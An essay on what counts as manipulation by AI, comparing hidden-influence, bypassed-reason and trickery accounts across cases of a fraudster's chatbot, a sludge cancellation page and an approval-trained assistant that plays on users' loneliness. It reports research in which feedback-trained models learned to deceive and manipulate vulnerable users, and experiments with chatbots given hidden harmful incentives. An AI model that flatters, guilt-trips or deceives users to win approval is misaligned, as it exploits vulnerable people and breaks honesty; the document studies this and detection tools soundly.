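# What counts as manipulation by AI: hidden influence, bypassed reason and the question of intention

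## Manipulation and the difficulty that AI raises

Influence is any effect that one person or thing has on what another believes, feels, wants or does. Much of it is harmless, as when a passenger shouts a warning to the driver or a very tall man intimidates strangers without meaning to. People use the word "manipulation" for a smaller and less respectable group of influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces them with the example of Irving, who has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants, so he tries other methods. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the merits of his plan, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Most people would call most of this manipulation, though it's hard to say what nagging has in common with exaggeration.

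Philosophers paid manipulation little attention until recently, and when they did, they had human manipulators in mind. The philosopher Robert Noggle took it up early. His *Manipulative Actions* (1996) collects eight cases, including a swindler who poses as a police officer to get at someone's savings, an adult who sulks until a friend gives in, and the students who supposedly conditioned the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Noggle describes the manipulator as adjusting another person's "psychological levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. The metaphor suggests that someone is operating the levers. In the stock example this is Iago, who has a goal and chooses his methods to reach it, such as planting a handkerchief so that Othello will falsely believe his wife is unfaithful.

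People now also accuse recommendation algorithms and chatbots of manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) considers the reply that this is loose talk, and that the real manipulators are the engineers and companies behind the software. Sometimes that must be right. But suppose an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest people, and measures interest by how long they watch. The algorithm ends up showing everybody extremist propaganda, because sympathisers enjoy it and other people can't look away. Something seems to have manipulated the horrified viewers, but the engineer had no idea this would happen, and the algorithm doesn't seem to have intentions. Most philosophers who work on manipulation think it requires a manipulator who intends, consciously or not, to get the target to do something. So either the viewers weren't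 manipulated, or the usual account of manipulation leaves something out.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, make a related point about blame. Othello can learn who deceived him and be angry with that person, whereas someone who has lost an evening to a video feed may not be able to say who was responsible, or whether any person was. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a chatbot that a woman confides in as an old friend, a patient listener who reassured her when she lost her job. Fluent, responsive text encourages readers to treat it as the work of someone with intentions, even when they don't believe that anyone is there. A user's strong sense that somebody is trying to influence them is therefore weak evidence that anyone is.

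### Between rational persuasion and coercion

A common way to understand manipulation is to compare it with other forms of influence. Rational persuasion, at one end of the range, means offering reasons and evidence that the target can weigh. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, adds that the arguments must be honest and that the target should come to endorse the new belief authentically. A doctor persuades in this sense by explaining what an operation is likely to achieve and then leaving the decision to the patient.

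Coercion, at the other end, is influence by force or by threats that leave the target no reasonable alternative. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, such as pushing or imprisoning someone, from volitional coercion, where the victim still acts, but to avoid harm. The textbook example of the volitional kind is "Your money or your life." Even coercion is hard to define, because a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and whether they would be worse off depends on the baseline. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating in return for a favour. This proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires.

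Manipulation seems to fall somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. People who give in to a guilt trip still choose, in a way that people at gunpoint barely do, but nobody has given them good reasons for their choice. One could easily go on to define manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion.

The definition of manipulation as whatever influence lies between rational persuasion and coercion is too broad. The standard counterexample is a job applicant who dresses up for the interview. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one smart outfit on one occasion is very weak evidence of what a person is like from day to day, so the good impression it makes is at least partly non-rational. The applicant doesn't threaten anyone either. By this definition, the applicant has manipulated the interviewers, which hardly anyone would accept. Graphic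 pictures of the effects of smoking, shown to people who already know the facts, raise the same problem.

A defender could accept the result and say that dressing up is harmless manipulation. But then we need to know what separates the harmless kind from Iago's kind, which is more or less the question we started with. The definition is also a poor guide for anyone building software. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells them to be ashamed of the meal they just ordered. That message lies between argument and threat, but so does a friendly greeting or a cheerful colour scheme. A company that removed everything in between would lose nearly all of its product and still not know what was wrong with the message about shame. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, also worry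 that defining manipulation by contrast with persuasion and coercion relies on two concepts that philosophers don't understand very well either.

Research on AI systems uses these words in more than one way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing beliefs or behaviour, so manipulation is one kind of persuasion. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "persuasion" for open appeals to someone's capacity to deliberate, so manipulation is something other than persuasion. That difference is only verbal, but the papers also differ more importantly on what manipulation requires. In the first, manipulation *deliberately* subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy; in the second, it *covertly* undermines a person's decisions. Read literally, the first definition excludes the unlucky Instagram engineer's algorithm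 without any argument about whether it should count, and the second excludes nagging because nagging is done openly.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Disputes about manipulation tend to mix two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question (which influences are manipulation?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, likewise expects any theory of manipulation to explain both what the word means and the moral status of manipulation. Proposed answers to the identification question appeal to influence that is hidden, bypasses reason or induces mistakes, while answers to the evaluation question appeal to considerations such as harm, lost autonomy or the treatment of people as tools.

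The answers to what manipulation is and whether it is always wrong constrain each other. Someone who defines manipulation as all influence between persuasion and coercion, and who thinks it is always wrong, must conclude that a job applicant does wrong by wearing a suit to an interview.

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, or as wrongful influence other than coercion, though doing so would settle both questions at once. The main objection, from Allen Wood, is that such a definition keeps the word from explaining why something is wrong. Suppose someone asks what is so bad about a certain social media feed, and a friend answers that it manipulates people. If "manipulates" just means "influences wrongly", the friend has said little more than that the feed is bad because it is bad. Wood would rather use words like "manipulation" and "coercion" to pick out facts about a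 situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it.

The definition also seems to get some cases wrong. Wood describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when the alternative was to have security drag the heckler out, and Jongepier and Klenk suggest that we might well applaud. The usual defence is that the manipulation was still wrong *to some extent* but that something else outweighed the wrong. This is plausible for the heckler, but less plausible for a playwright who manipulates the feelings of an audience that paid for that experience.

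Still, a definition of manipulation need not be entirely morally neutral. Defining manipulation partly in terms of deception helps explain its bad reputation, because there are independent reasons to object to deception. Most philosophers reject only definitions that include wrongness itself, in the way that "murder" means wrongful killing. Theorists of coercion likewise disagree about whether coercion is illegitimate by definition. In Kiener's examples, a robber says "give me the money or I will shoot" and a police officer says "drop the gun or I will shoot". If coercion has to be illegitimate, only the robber coerces. Otherwise both do, and the officer is justified.

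A definition of manipulation that requires wrongdoing seems especially unhelpful for AI. When nobody planned an influence, the dispute is about whether anyone did wrong, and such a definition can't help settle it because we would need to know the answer before applying it.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk also distinguishes the act of manipulating from what happens to the person who is manipulated. A theory of the act need not also be a theory of what the target undergoes, so someone could, at least in principle, have been manipulated by technology that has no intentions.

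### Training towards a measured objective

A machine could come to influence people in ways nobody planned because of how developers build machine-learning systems. Such a system contains a very large set of adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Developers choose a score, called the objective, and run a procedure that sets these numbers automatically. The system produces an output, the procedure scores it and shifts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Training therefore searches for the numbers that give the highest average score, and no line of code describes the resulting behaviour.

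The score has to be something a computer can count, such as clicks, minutes watched or presses of a thumbs-up button. It stands in for something developers care about but can't count directly, such as whether people found a video interesting. In the Instagram example, a minute of fascinated disgust counts as much as a minute of pleasure.

A simpler process, which can be called tuning, resembles training but involves no learning inside the system. Software shows different versions of a web page to different visitors, counts what each group buys, and keeps the version that does best. As in training, results determine which behaviour is kept, regardless of how the behaviour produced them.

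This matters for manipulation because people are part of what these systems act on. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that intelligent agents change their surroundings to further their objectives, and that those surroundings sometimes include people's minds. If flattering or frightening a user raises the score a system is trained to maximise, training will tend to favour that behaviour.

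Williams and Carroll (2024) showed this happening in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, by reinforcement learning, the score-and-adjust procedure described above. Simulated users provided the score by approving or disapproving of the replies. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with the rest.

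Manipulating only the vulnerable users can win more approval than being honest with everyone, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 2 in every 100 users are vulnerable. Honest, helpful replies win approval 60% of the time from vulnerable users and 80% of the time from the others. Manipulative replies win approval 95% of the time from vulnerable users but only 20% of the time from the others, who find them creepy.

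| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | 21.5% |
| Help everyone honestly | 79.6% |
| Manipulate the vulnerable, help the rest honestly | 80.3% |

The highest average is only slightly above the next, but training still pushes the system towards it, provided the system can tell from what people write which group they belong to. The experiment used simulated users, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real ones. It does establish that the pressure is real and can produce this result without anyone asking for it.

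### Three test cases

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists several problems of influence: people can use AI agents to influence other people, agents can influence their own users, outsiders can hijack an agent with planted instructions, and companies can shape an agent's behaviour through default settings and commercial incentives. A definition of manipulation that works for one of these may fail for another. The three cases below differ mainly in how much any human wanted the influence. In each, the developer is whoever built and trained the system, and the deployer is whoever uses it on other people.

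A fraudster tells a chatbot to write text messages to parents in the voice of a child who has lost their phone, is stranded somewhere frightening and needs money at once. The chatbot writes them fluently and in any quantity. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024) warns of this danger, that generative AI lets fraudsters produce influence automatically. A mother reads one of the messages, panics and pays, without knowing that a chatbot was involved. The fraudster, who is the deployer, intends the false belief, the panic and the payment. The developer meant to build a general writing tool and may well forbid this use in its terms.

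An online shop sells subscriptions. Its manager buys software that assembles page designs from ready-made buttons, wording and steps, tests them on customers and adopts whichever produces the most sales, including renewals. After some weeks, the software adopts a design that makes customers who want to cancel click through many screens, re-enter their details and then confirm by telephone during office hours. Many give up and pay for another month. Every word on the page is true, and customers notice how exhausting the process is. The manager intends to sell more and has never looked at the cancellation page. The developer intends to supply a tool that raises its clients' sales. No one drew the winning design or chose it because it was exhausting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for deliberate efforts to discourage an action by making it needlessly difficult. Cancelling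 the shop's subscription is needlessly difficult, but it isn't obvious who deliberately made it so.

Suppose a company trains a conversational assistant on its users' approval and also runs the service, so it is both developer and deployer. Most people get ordinary, useful help. But when someone's messages suggest loneliness, the assistant writes that it has missed them, hints that their friends don't understand them as well as it does, and sounds hurt when they say "good night". It learned to do this in training because lonely users pressed the thumbs-up button for these replies. The case resembles Williams and Carroll's experiment, but with real people instead of simulated ones. The company intends to offer an assistant that people find helpful and like using. The users who pressed the button intended only to say that they liked a reply. Nobody wrote an instruction about loneliness, and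 nobody at the company knows that the assistant treats lonely people differently.

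## Hidden influence

The lonely user of the conversational assistant doesn't know that it sounds hurt when she says "good night" because other lonely people rewarded that reply. Perhaps the assistant is manipulative because it influences her in a way she can't see. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known version of this idea, the hidden influence account, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if the target isn't conscious of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

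*Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (2019), a longer article by the same authors in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, strictly speaking requires only that the influence be hidden and that the hiding be intended. Manipulators usually hide their influence by exploiting weaknesses, and targeting the weaknesses of one particular person makes it more effective and more worrying. The article also treats "manipulate" as a success word, like "deceive". An attempt that has no effect on the target's decision isn't yet manipulation, just as a lie that nobody believes doesn't deceive anyone.

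The political theorist Alan Ware proposed a similar condition in 1981. On his view, A manipulates B only if B doesn't know or doesn't understand how A affects B's choices. This condition is easier to meet than that of Susser and colleagues, who also ask whether the target could easily have found out. A target who never thought about the matter would satisfy Ware's condition.

Susser and colleagues use two examples to argue that manipulation must be hidden, both about someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one, her friends put the finest martinis in front of her until she gives in. In the other, friends who know she worries about her weight share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. On their account, only the second group manipulates her, even though it leads her to the choice she herself thinks is better. She knew what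 the first group was doing and could take it into account, but she carried out the second group's plan while believing the decision was all her own, and she would feel played if she found out.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence also distinguishes it from rational persuasion and coercion, which are both visible to the person being influenced. A robber, for example, needs the victim to understand the threat.

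The account fits online profiling particularly well. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or like "a failure". Facebook denied that it had used this to target advertisements, but hidden influence relies on this kind of information. Adaptive interfaces make the information easy to use. Everyone who drives past a billboard sees the same billboard, so people can compare what they saw and notice the trick, but an app can change for each user and keep adjusting based on the results. People also stop noticing digital platforms through habit, so the Georgetown article compares them to eyeglasses, which people look through and forget they are wearing.

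In an example from Susser and colleagues, a psychiatrist advertises on a health website, which is unobjectionable. But if software shows the advertisement only to people it classifies as likely to be depressed, at the hours when it predicts they will feel worst, this is manipulative on the hidden influence account, even though the wording is the same.

### Hiding the intention instead

People often know that someone is influencing them but not why. Othello knows that Iago is giving him advice but not that Iago wants to destroy him. Some philosophers therefore hold that the manipulator's intention, rather than the influence itself, has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two of them: Radim Bělohrad (2019), who holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield (2020), who holds that they use methods that obscure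 their intentions and make them deniable.

A definition that requires a hidden aim fits Iago better, but it doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parents know what the teenager wants. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke are just as open about their aim. Whitfield's version requires only plausible deniability, which is less than secrecy, but a teenager who keeps asking for the phone can't plausibly deny wanting it, and the nagging may still work.

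The variant is also hard to apply to software, because a recommendation algorithm that has no intentions can't misrepresent them. The variant could then apply only to the people behind the algorithm, and in the Instagram example the engineer had nothing to hide.

### Can manipulation be open?

Suppose an estate agent bakes cookies before a house viewing. The visitors can all smell them, so in one sense nothing is hidden, but most don't realise that the agent planned the smell, or that it is making the kitchen feel like home. One visitor has read about this trick and recognises it, yet she still likes the house more than she expected to. If manipulation has to be hidden, the agent manipulated everyone except her, even though the agent did the same thing to all of them and it affected her in much the same way.

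Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*, collects cases of this kind. One, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. In another, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

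Susser and colleagues give one of several replies in defense of the account in the Georgetown article. They argue that if the target of an open guilt trip can't resist it, it is coercion, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has simply acted on bad reasons. This seems to overlook influences that are hard to resist without being irresistible, which are the ones people tend to complain about. Janice's father doesn't force her to do anything, and his worrying is hard to describe as a threat that leaves her no reasonable alternative.

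Their other 2019 paper has a better reply, which is that people who use guilt "openly" are usually trying to disguise it, but doing it badly. We may call such people manipulative because they often attempt to manipulate, even if this attempt fooled nobody.

The best reply, I would suggest on the defenders' behalf, is that a target can know *that* someone is influencing her without understanding *how*.

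Susser and colleagues describe a manager who threatens her staff with a convincing fake gun. The staff know that she is influencing them, but she has misled them about how. Janice may likewise see that her father is using guilt without noticing that the guilt is far out of proportion to anything she has done. The hidden-influence account can therefore count many guilt trips as manipulation. It still doesn't cover nagging or the case of Zaire, who understands the method better than most people who use it.

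Customers who can't face cancelling their subscription also know what is happening to them, so Susser and colleagues would probably accept that this isn't manipulation. Susser and colleagues discuss how Uber, the ride-hailing company, queues up a driver's next trip before the driver has decided whether to keep working. Drivers may feel pressured, but they probably don't feel tricked, so the practice isn't obviously manipulative, though it may be wrong for other reasons. The same view of the cancellation page is defensible, since wearing people down is objectionable even if it isn't manipulation. The hidden-influence account may apply better to the earlier decision to subscribe. If the sign-up page didn't reveal how hard it would be to leave, something hidden did affect that choice.

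### Hidden but harmless

Many influences go unnoticed without being manipulative. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation. The patient may not notice what the nurse does, but the nurse isn't trying to hide it.

Ordinary mental shortcuts cause the same trouble on a larger scale. People judge a price partly by the first price they saw, and they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They rarely notice doing either. A menu in alphabetical order has to put some price at the top, and that price will affect what diners think of the others, but the restaurant hasn't manipulated anyone.

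Susser and colleagues can answer both examples by requiring that the influence be hidden intentionally. Cass Sunstein raises a harder problem about how much an honest influencer has to reveal. If a government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues say no, because people rely on reasonable assumptions, and the average smoker can tell that the health authorities are using fear and disgust to discourage smoking. But if it came out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink instead, smokers' usual assumptions would have been wrong, and they would be right to feel manipulated.

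This makes the account more plausible, but it also makes its verdicts depend on what people generally know. If every buyer learned about the cookies, baking them would stop being manipulation, however well it worked. People haven't yet settled what to assume about chatbots, so it's hard to say what a reasonable person thinks is going on when a chatbot writes "I missed you."

### What an AI system can hide

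When the influence comes from an AI system, at least four things might be hidden: that a machine is speaking, who pays for it, what outcome it steers toward, and which weakness it uses. It matters which of these the definition refers to. The table applies each one to the three test cases, leaving aside for now whether anyone intended to hide it.

| What is hidden | Fraudster's texts | Cancellation page | Assistant and lonely users | Matching disclosure |
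|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine is speaking | Yes: the mother thinks her child wrote them | Probably: customers assume a person designed the page | No | "Software produced this" |
| Who pays for it | Yes | No: it is plainly the shop | No: users know whose service it is | The name of the company or person behind it |
| What outcome it seeks | No: the texts openly ask for money | No: the shop wants customers to stay | Yes: users don't know that it seeks their approval | What training or testing rewarded |
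| Which weakness it uses | Yes: a parent's panic | No: customers can feel their patience running out | Yes: loneliness | "This reply appeals to your loneliness" |

No two rows contain the same verdicts. The bottom row probably comes closest to what most people would say, since the texts and the assistant are classified as manipulation but the cancellation page is not. It also requires the most difficult disclosure. The company doesn't know that the assistant plays on loneliness, so it can't tell its users without first testing how the assistant treats lonely people.

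Disclosure works best when the deployer is honest and the influence depends on ignorance. The easier disclosures would often not help. A legal duty to reveal that a machine is speaking does nothing for lonely users who already know that, and the fraudster won't obey it. The shop could post a notice explaining exactly how its software arrived at the cancellation page, but customers would still have to phone during office hours to cancel.

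On the strict account, manipulation requires that someone intends to hide the influence, so the assistant no longer counts as manipulating its users. They can't see why it behaves as it does, but nobody is hiding this from them. Susser and colleagues also define a broader category of "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Since Williams and Carroll's experiment, a reasonable developer might well expect training on approval to produce an assistant like this one. But the developer would be expecting influence that nobody intends to hide, which isn't manipulation on the strict account. The account would cover the assistant only if it dropped the requirement of intention.

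### Does revealing an influence weaken it?

Susser and colleagues claim that once people know about an influence, they take it into account like any other factor in a decision. If so, revealing the influence should weaken it. Two experiments from 2026 help test this prediction.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign, and either did or didn't use personal information about the participant. In the other two, it had no hidden incentive. For instance, someone who wondered whether to start investing might get a chatbot with a secret commercial motive. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as the claim that investing more money is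 generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, giving a chatbot a harmful hidden incentive doubled the odds that participants would move towards the harmful belief. The paper also reports an average change of about 16 points, but this counts movement in either direction and includes the groups whose chatbot had no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure the incentive's effect. The experiment also doesn't show that secrecy was responsible, because participants learned of the incentive only after their final rating and no group talked to a chatbot whose incentive was disclosed from the start.

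The researchers scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was weak, at 0.14. A detector that relies on suspicious wording could therefore easily flag harmless messages and miss effective ones.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, and gave 238 of them an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked on a tagged reply saw the phrase that applied the pressure, how it might be affecting them, and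 the hidden incentive it might serve.

With DISARM, participants moved an average of 3.3 points towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting, 78% less than the 15.3 points without it. They also had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. Participants' confidence in their final beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

So revealing an influence can weaken it a great deal, but it's less clear which revelation had that effect. Everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, and DISARM revealed the tactic and the incentive together, along with a general warning. Some of the effect could also be plain distrust. Nobody used DISARM with an honest chatbot, so we don't know how much good advice it would have led people to reject.

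DISARM would also be hard to apply in practice to the assistant that flatters lonely users. The chatbot in the experiment planned its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM read the plan. The flattering assistant has no written plan, so an interface would have to identify its tactics from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues had a language model try this, its agreement with human annotators was close to chance, and the two humans agreed only moderately with each other.

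DISARM supports the hidden influence account's claim about how knowledge affects people, but it doesn't settle the definition, because manipulation can be easier when it is hidden without having to be hidden. Some participants presumably read the warnings, understood them and moved towards the harmful belief anyway, and it seems odd to say that the chatbot manipulated the others but not them. Noticing also didn't always lead to resistance, as 40.5% of the messages from DISARM users showed no pushback and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

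### The burden on the target

Klenk objects that the hidden influence account makes manipulation depend on the target rather than the influencer. Suppose a car dealer slyly appeals to a customer's pride by asking what her colleagues would think if they saw her in the more expensive model. If she sees through this, the account implies that the dealer didn't manipulate her. But the dealer has done the same thing either way, and it seems strange that whether this counts as manipulation should depend on her alertness or on luck. On Klenk's own alternative, the indifference view, it depends on what the influencer cares about.

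He thinks this leads to moral and practical problems. If customers could prevent manipulation by paying attention, people may conclude that they ought to, and that those who don't are partly at fault. Governments might then prefer to educate the public, which is usually easier than restraining companies.

The natural reply is that attempted manipulation can be wrong too. If a guest smells poison in the wine and puts down the glass, the poisoner has failed, but we don't conclude that guests have a duty to check their wine, or that the law should teach them to check it instead of prohibiting poisoning. Similarly, the dealer tried to manipulate the customer, and we can blame him for that whether or not she noticed. Klenk says that Susser and colleagues reject this reply because they count influence as manipulation only if it stays hidden. But they also write that "attempted covertness" is central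 to manipulation, so they seem more able to accept the reply than he allows.

The reply also allows us to hold companies responsible. Smith and colleagues built a tool for users, but they argue that resistance shouldn't be the user's responsibility alone, and that the system should change course when a user refuses or asks for balance. However, the reply works only if someone tried to hide something, as the dealer and the fraudster did. The company behind the assistant never tried to hide anything from its lonely users, so under this account it isn't guilty of even a failed attempt.

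## Bypassed reason and induced mistakes

Many people are troubled by the assistant's effect on the lonely user's thinking. She stays up talking because a piece of software sounded hurt, which is a poor reason to stay up, and she may not much care whether anyone hid anything from her. People often express this worry by saying that manipulation bypasses reason. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour by language models over several turns of conversation, similarly defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that "interferes with, overrides, or bypasses" people's rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. Its examples include coercing users into giving way, which is hard to do covertly, so the definition may be narrower than what the researchers wanted to measure.

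A bypass goes round something. Whether manipulation bypasses reason depends a great deal on what one thinks it goes round.

### Three readings of "bypassing reason"

On a literal reading, an influence bypasses reason if it produces behaviour without any deliberation. The usual example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which the words "Drink Coke" flash up too briefly to notice and the audience buys Coke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such techniques almost certainly don't work nearly this well, but would clearly be manipulation if they did. On this reading, though, hardly anything else would count as manipulation. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, she still deliberates, and her guilt is one of the things she considers. So none of Irving's tactics would be manipulation, and chatbots would almost never manipulate anyone, since they mostly influence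 people through words that people read and think about.

On a looser reading, manipulation bypasses *conscious* deliberation. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says it has a 90% survival rate than if the surgeon says it has a 10% fatality rate, and they don't notice that the wording made the difference. The hidden influence account is one version of this reading, and both have difficulty with nagging. Trust is another difficulty. As Klenk observes, people often accept what a credible source tells them at face value. Someone who asks a pharmacist how often to take a pill, and believes the answer, hasn't consciously weighed any evidence. Mental shortcuts can be just as reasonable. A person who has heard of only one of two foreign cities may guess that it is the larger, which is sensible if famous cities tend to be large.

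On a third reading, the target may deliberate consciously, but something other than a reason influences the deliberation. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", whereas coercion interferes with the person's options. By this standard, guilt trips and flattery are manipulation, but so are the graphic pictures on cigarette packets and much moral argument. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks another person to imagine being on the receiving end, which often works more through feeling than information. Cohen takes the objection further, arguing that if every influence of that sort bypasses reason, then all speech is manipulation. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, and listeners tell which from things like tone of voice, which isn't a reason for anything.

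Emotions can be reasonable. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer, so it seems a frightening picture of the disease needn't bypass reason. But then we have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, and we wanted the definition to tell us that. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein says that manipulation fails to respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He had earlier asked whether an influence "sufficiently" engages that capacity. Cohen replies that what is sufficient depends on prevailing norms, which people haven't yet settled for chatbots.

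### A voter and forty accurate facts

Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to talk to undecided voters about two candidates for mayor. The chatbot has thousands of true statements and records of which ones have swayed which kinds of voter. Over half an hour, it tells one woman forty accurate facts about bus routes, rents and the city's debts, choosing each only because it tends to sway people like her. She knows who runs the chatbot. She checks several of the facts, finds them correct, thinks it over and changes her vote.

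What the chatbot left out matters. In a *fair* version of the story, the omitted facts wouldn't have changed her mind. In a *lopsided* version, the chatbot never mentions that the present mayor inherited most of the debt or that the challenger plans to cut more buses, and she would have stuck with her original choice had she known.

The chatbot doesn't bypass her reason in either version, on any of the three readings. She deliberates, she does so consciously, and she weighs evidence. The only doubt is about the number of facts. Cohen lists overloading people with relevant information as one way to bypass their reasoning, and forty facts in half an hour is a lot, but the case would hardly change if there were only six.

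Many people will still feel that something is wrong, at least in the lopsided version. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein asks readers about a campaign advertisement that combines accurate but out-of-context quotations from an opponent with ugly photographs and terrifying music. The voter's case has no photographs or music, so it is a better test of whether an influence can be manipulative when it consists only of reasons.

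### Using reason badly

The philosopher Moti Gorin thinks manipulation can work without bypassing a person's reason. In his example, Jacques believes in God, and believes that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques reflects, is persuaded and kills himself. His rational capacities worked as they should, and James's plan depended on that.

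Gorin concludes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Influence tracks reasons, roughly speaking, if it is guided by what the target has reason to do and would stop if those reasons ran out. In the full definition, which Cohen quotes, A manipulates B if A deliberately and non-coercively influences B to do something and one of these conditions holds:

1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
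2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but this isn't what motivates A.
3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A deliberately gets B to act on some other reason.
4. A uses means that don't reliably track reasons, such as framing effects, default settings or background music.

Under the second condition, the campaign manipulates the voter even in the fair version, because it would have given her the same facts whether or not they were a good reason. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk reaches the same conclusion about a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins an election with good arguments for protecting it.

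It is less clear that this verdict is correct. Cohen describes a man called David who hopes to meet a friend of Dina's at a party. Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that people there could help her career. This doesn't seem manipulative, although David has an ulterior motive. It seems more manipulative if David, knowing that Dina is attracted to him, seeks her out and says the same thing unprompted. His motive is the same in both cases, so we can't use the definition to tell when the motive matters. It may also make a difference whether the voter went to the chatbot with a question or the chatbot messaged her first, and the four conditions don't cover this. The fourth condition is also about as broad as the third reading of "bypassing", since a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either.

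Massimo Renzo (2025) offers a narrower account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. He holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, so that they fall short, either by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. The manipulator exploits the target's agency rather than switching it off. Iago, for instance, needs Othello to draw conclusions from the handkerchief. This account seems to separate the two versions of the voter's story correctly. In the fair version, she responds to her reasons about as well as voters ever do. In the lopsided version, the campaign uses her willingness to follow evidence to lead her away from the choice that fuller evidence would support.

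The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges all accounts of this type to say which reasons count, and the fraudster's texts show why this matters. The mother who gets a message that seems to come from her stranded child has an excellent reason to send money, given what she believes, but no reason given the facts. If her reasons are relative to her beliefs, she responded to them perfectly, and the fraudster didn't make her fall short. So Renzo's account should refer to the reasons that the facts give her. The lonely user's case is harder, because a conversation can be good for her tonight and bad for her over a year. Whether the assistant makes her fall short depends on how much weight her longer-term interests should have, and people disagree about that even when no machine is involved.

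### Trickery

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which compared belief, desire and emotion to levers, also proposed ideal settings for them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever is most relevant to the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. On this account, manipulation is the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of these ideals, and deceiving someone about a fact is only one kind of manipulation. Iago gives Othello a false belief, but also a suspicion and a rage that nothing in Othello's marriage warrants.

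The trickery account judges an emotional appeal by whether the influencer is trying to improve the target's decision-making or degrade it. Smokers who know the statistics but feel nothing may be less afraid than they should be, and a graphic picture could correct this. Likewise, Noggle doesn't think it's manipulative to make people feel guilty about something clearly immoral. Cohen agrees that it usually isn't, but adds that people can be manipulative in how they rub in even deserved guilt.

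In 1996, Noggle held that the ideals that matter are the influencer's own. This makes manipulation resemble lying, which depends on whether speakers believe what they say. On this view, a man who is terrified of vaccines and frightens his neighbours isn't manipulating them, because he is trying to make them as afraid as he thinks they should be. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. The case of software seems to favour Hanna's standard, because the program that assembles the shop's cancellation page has no view about how anyone ought to feel.

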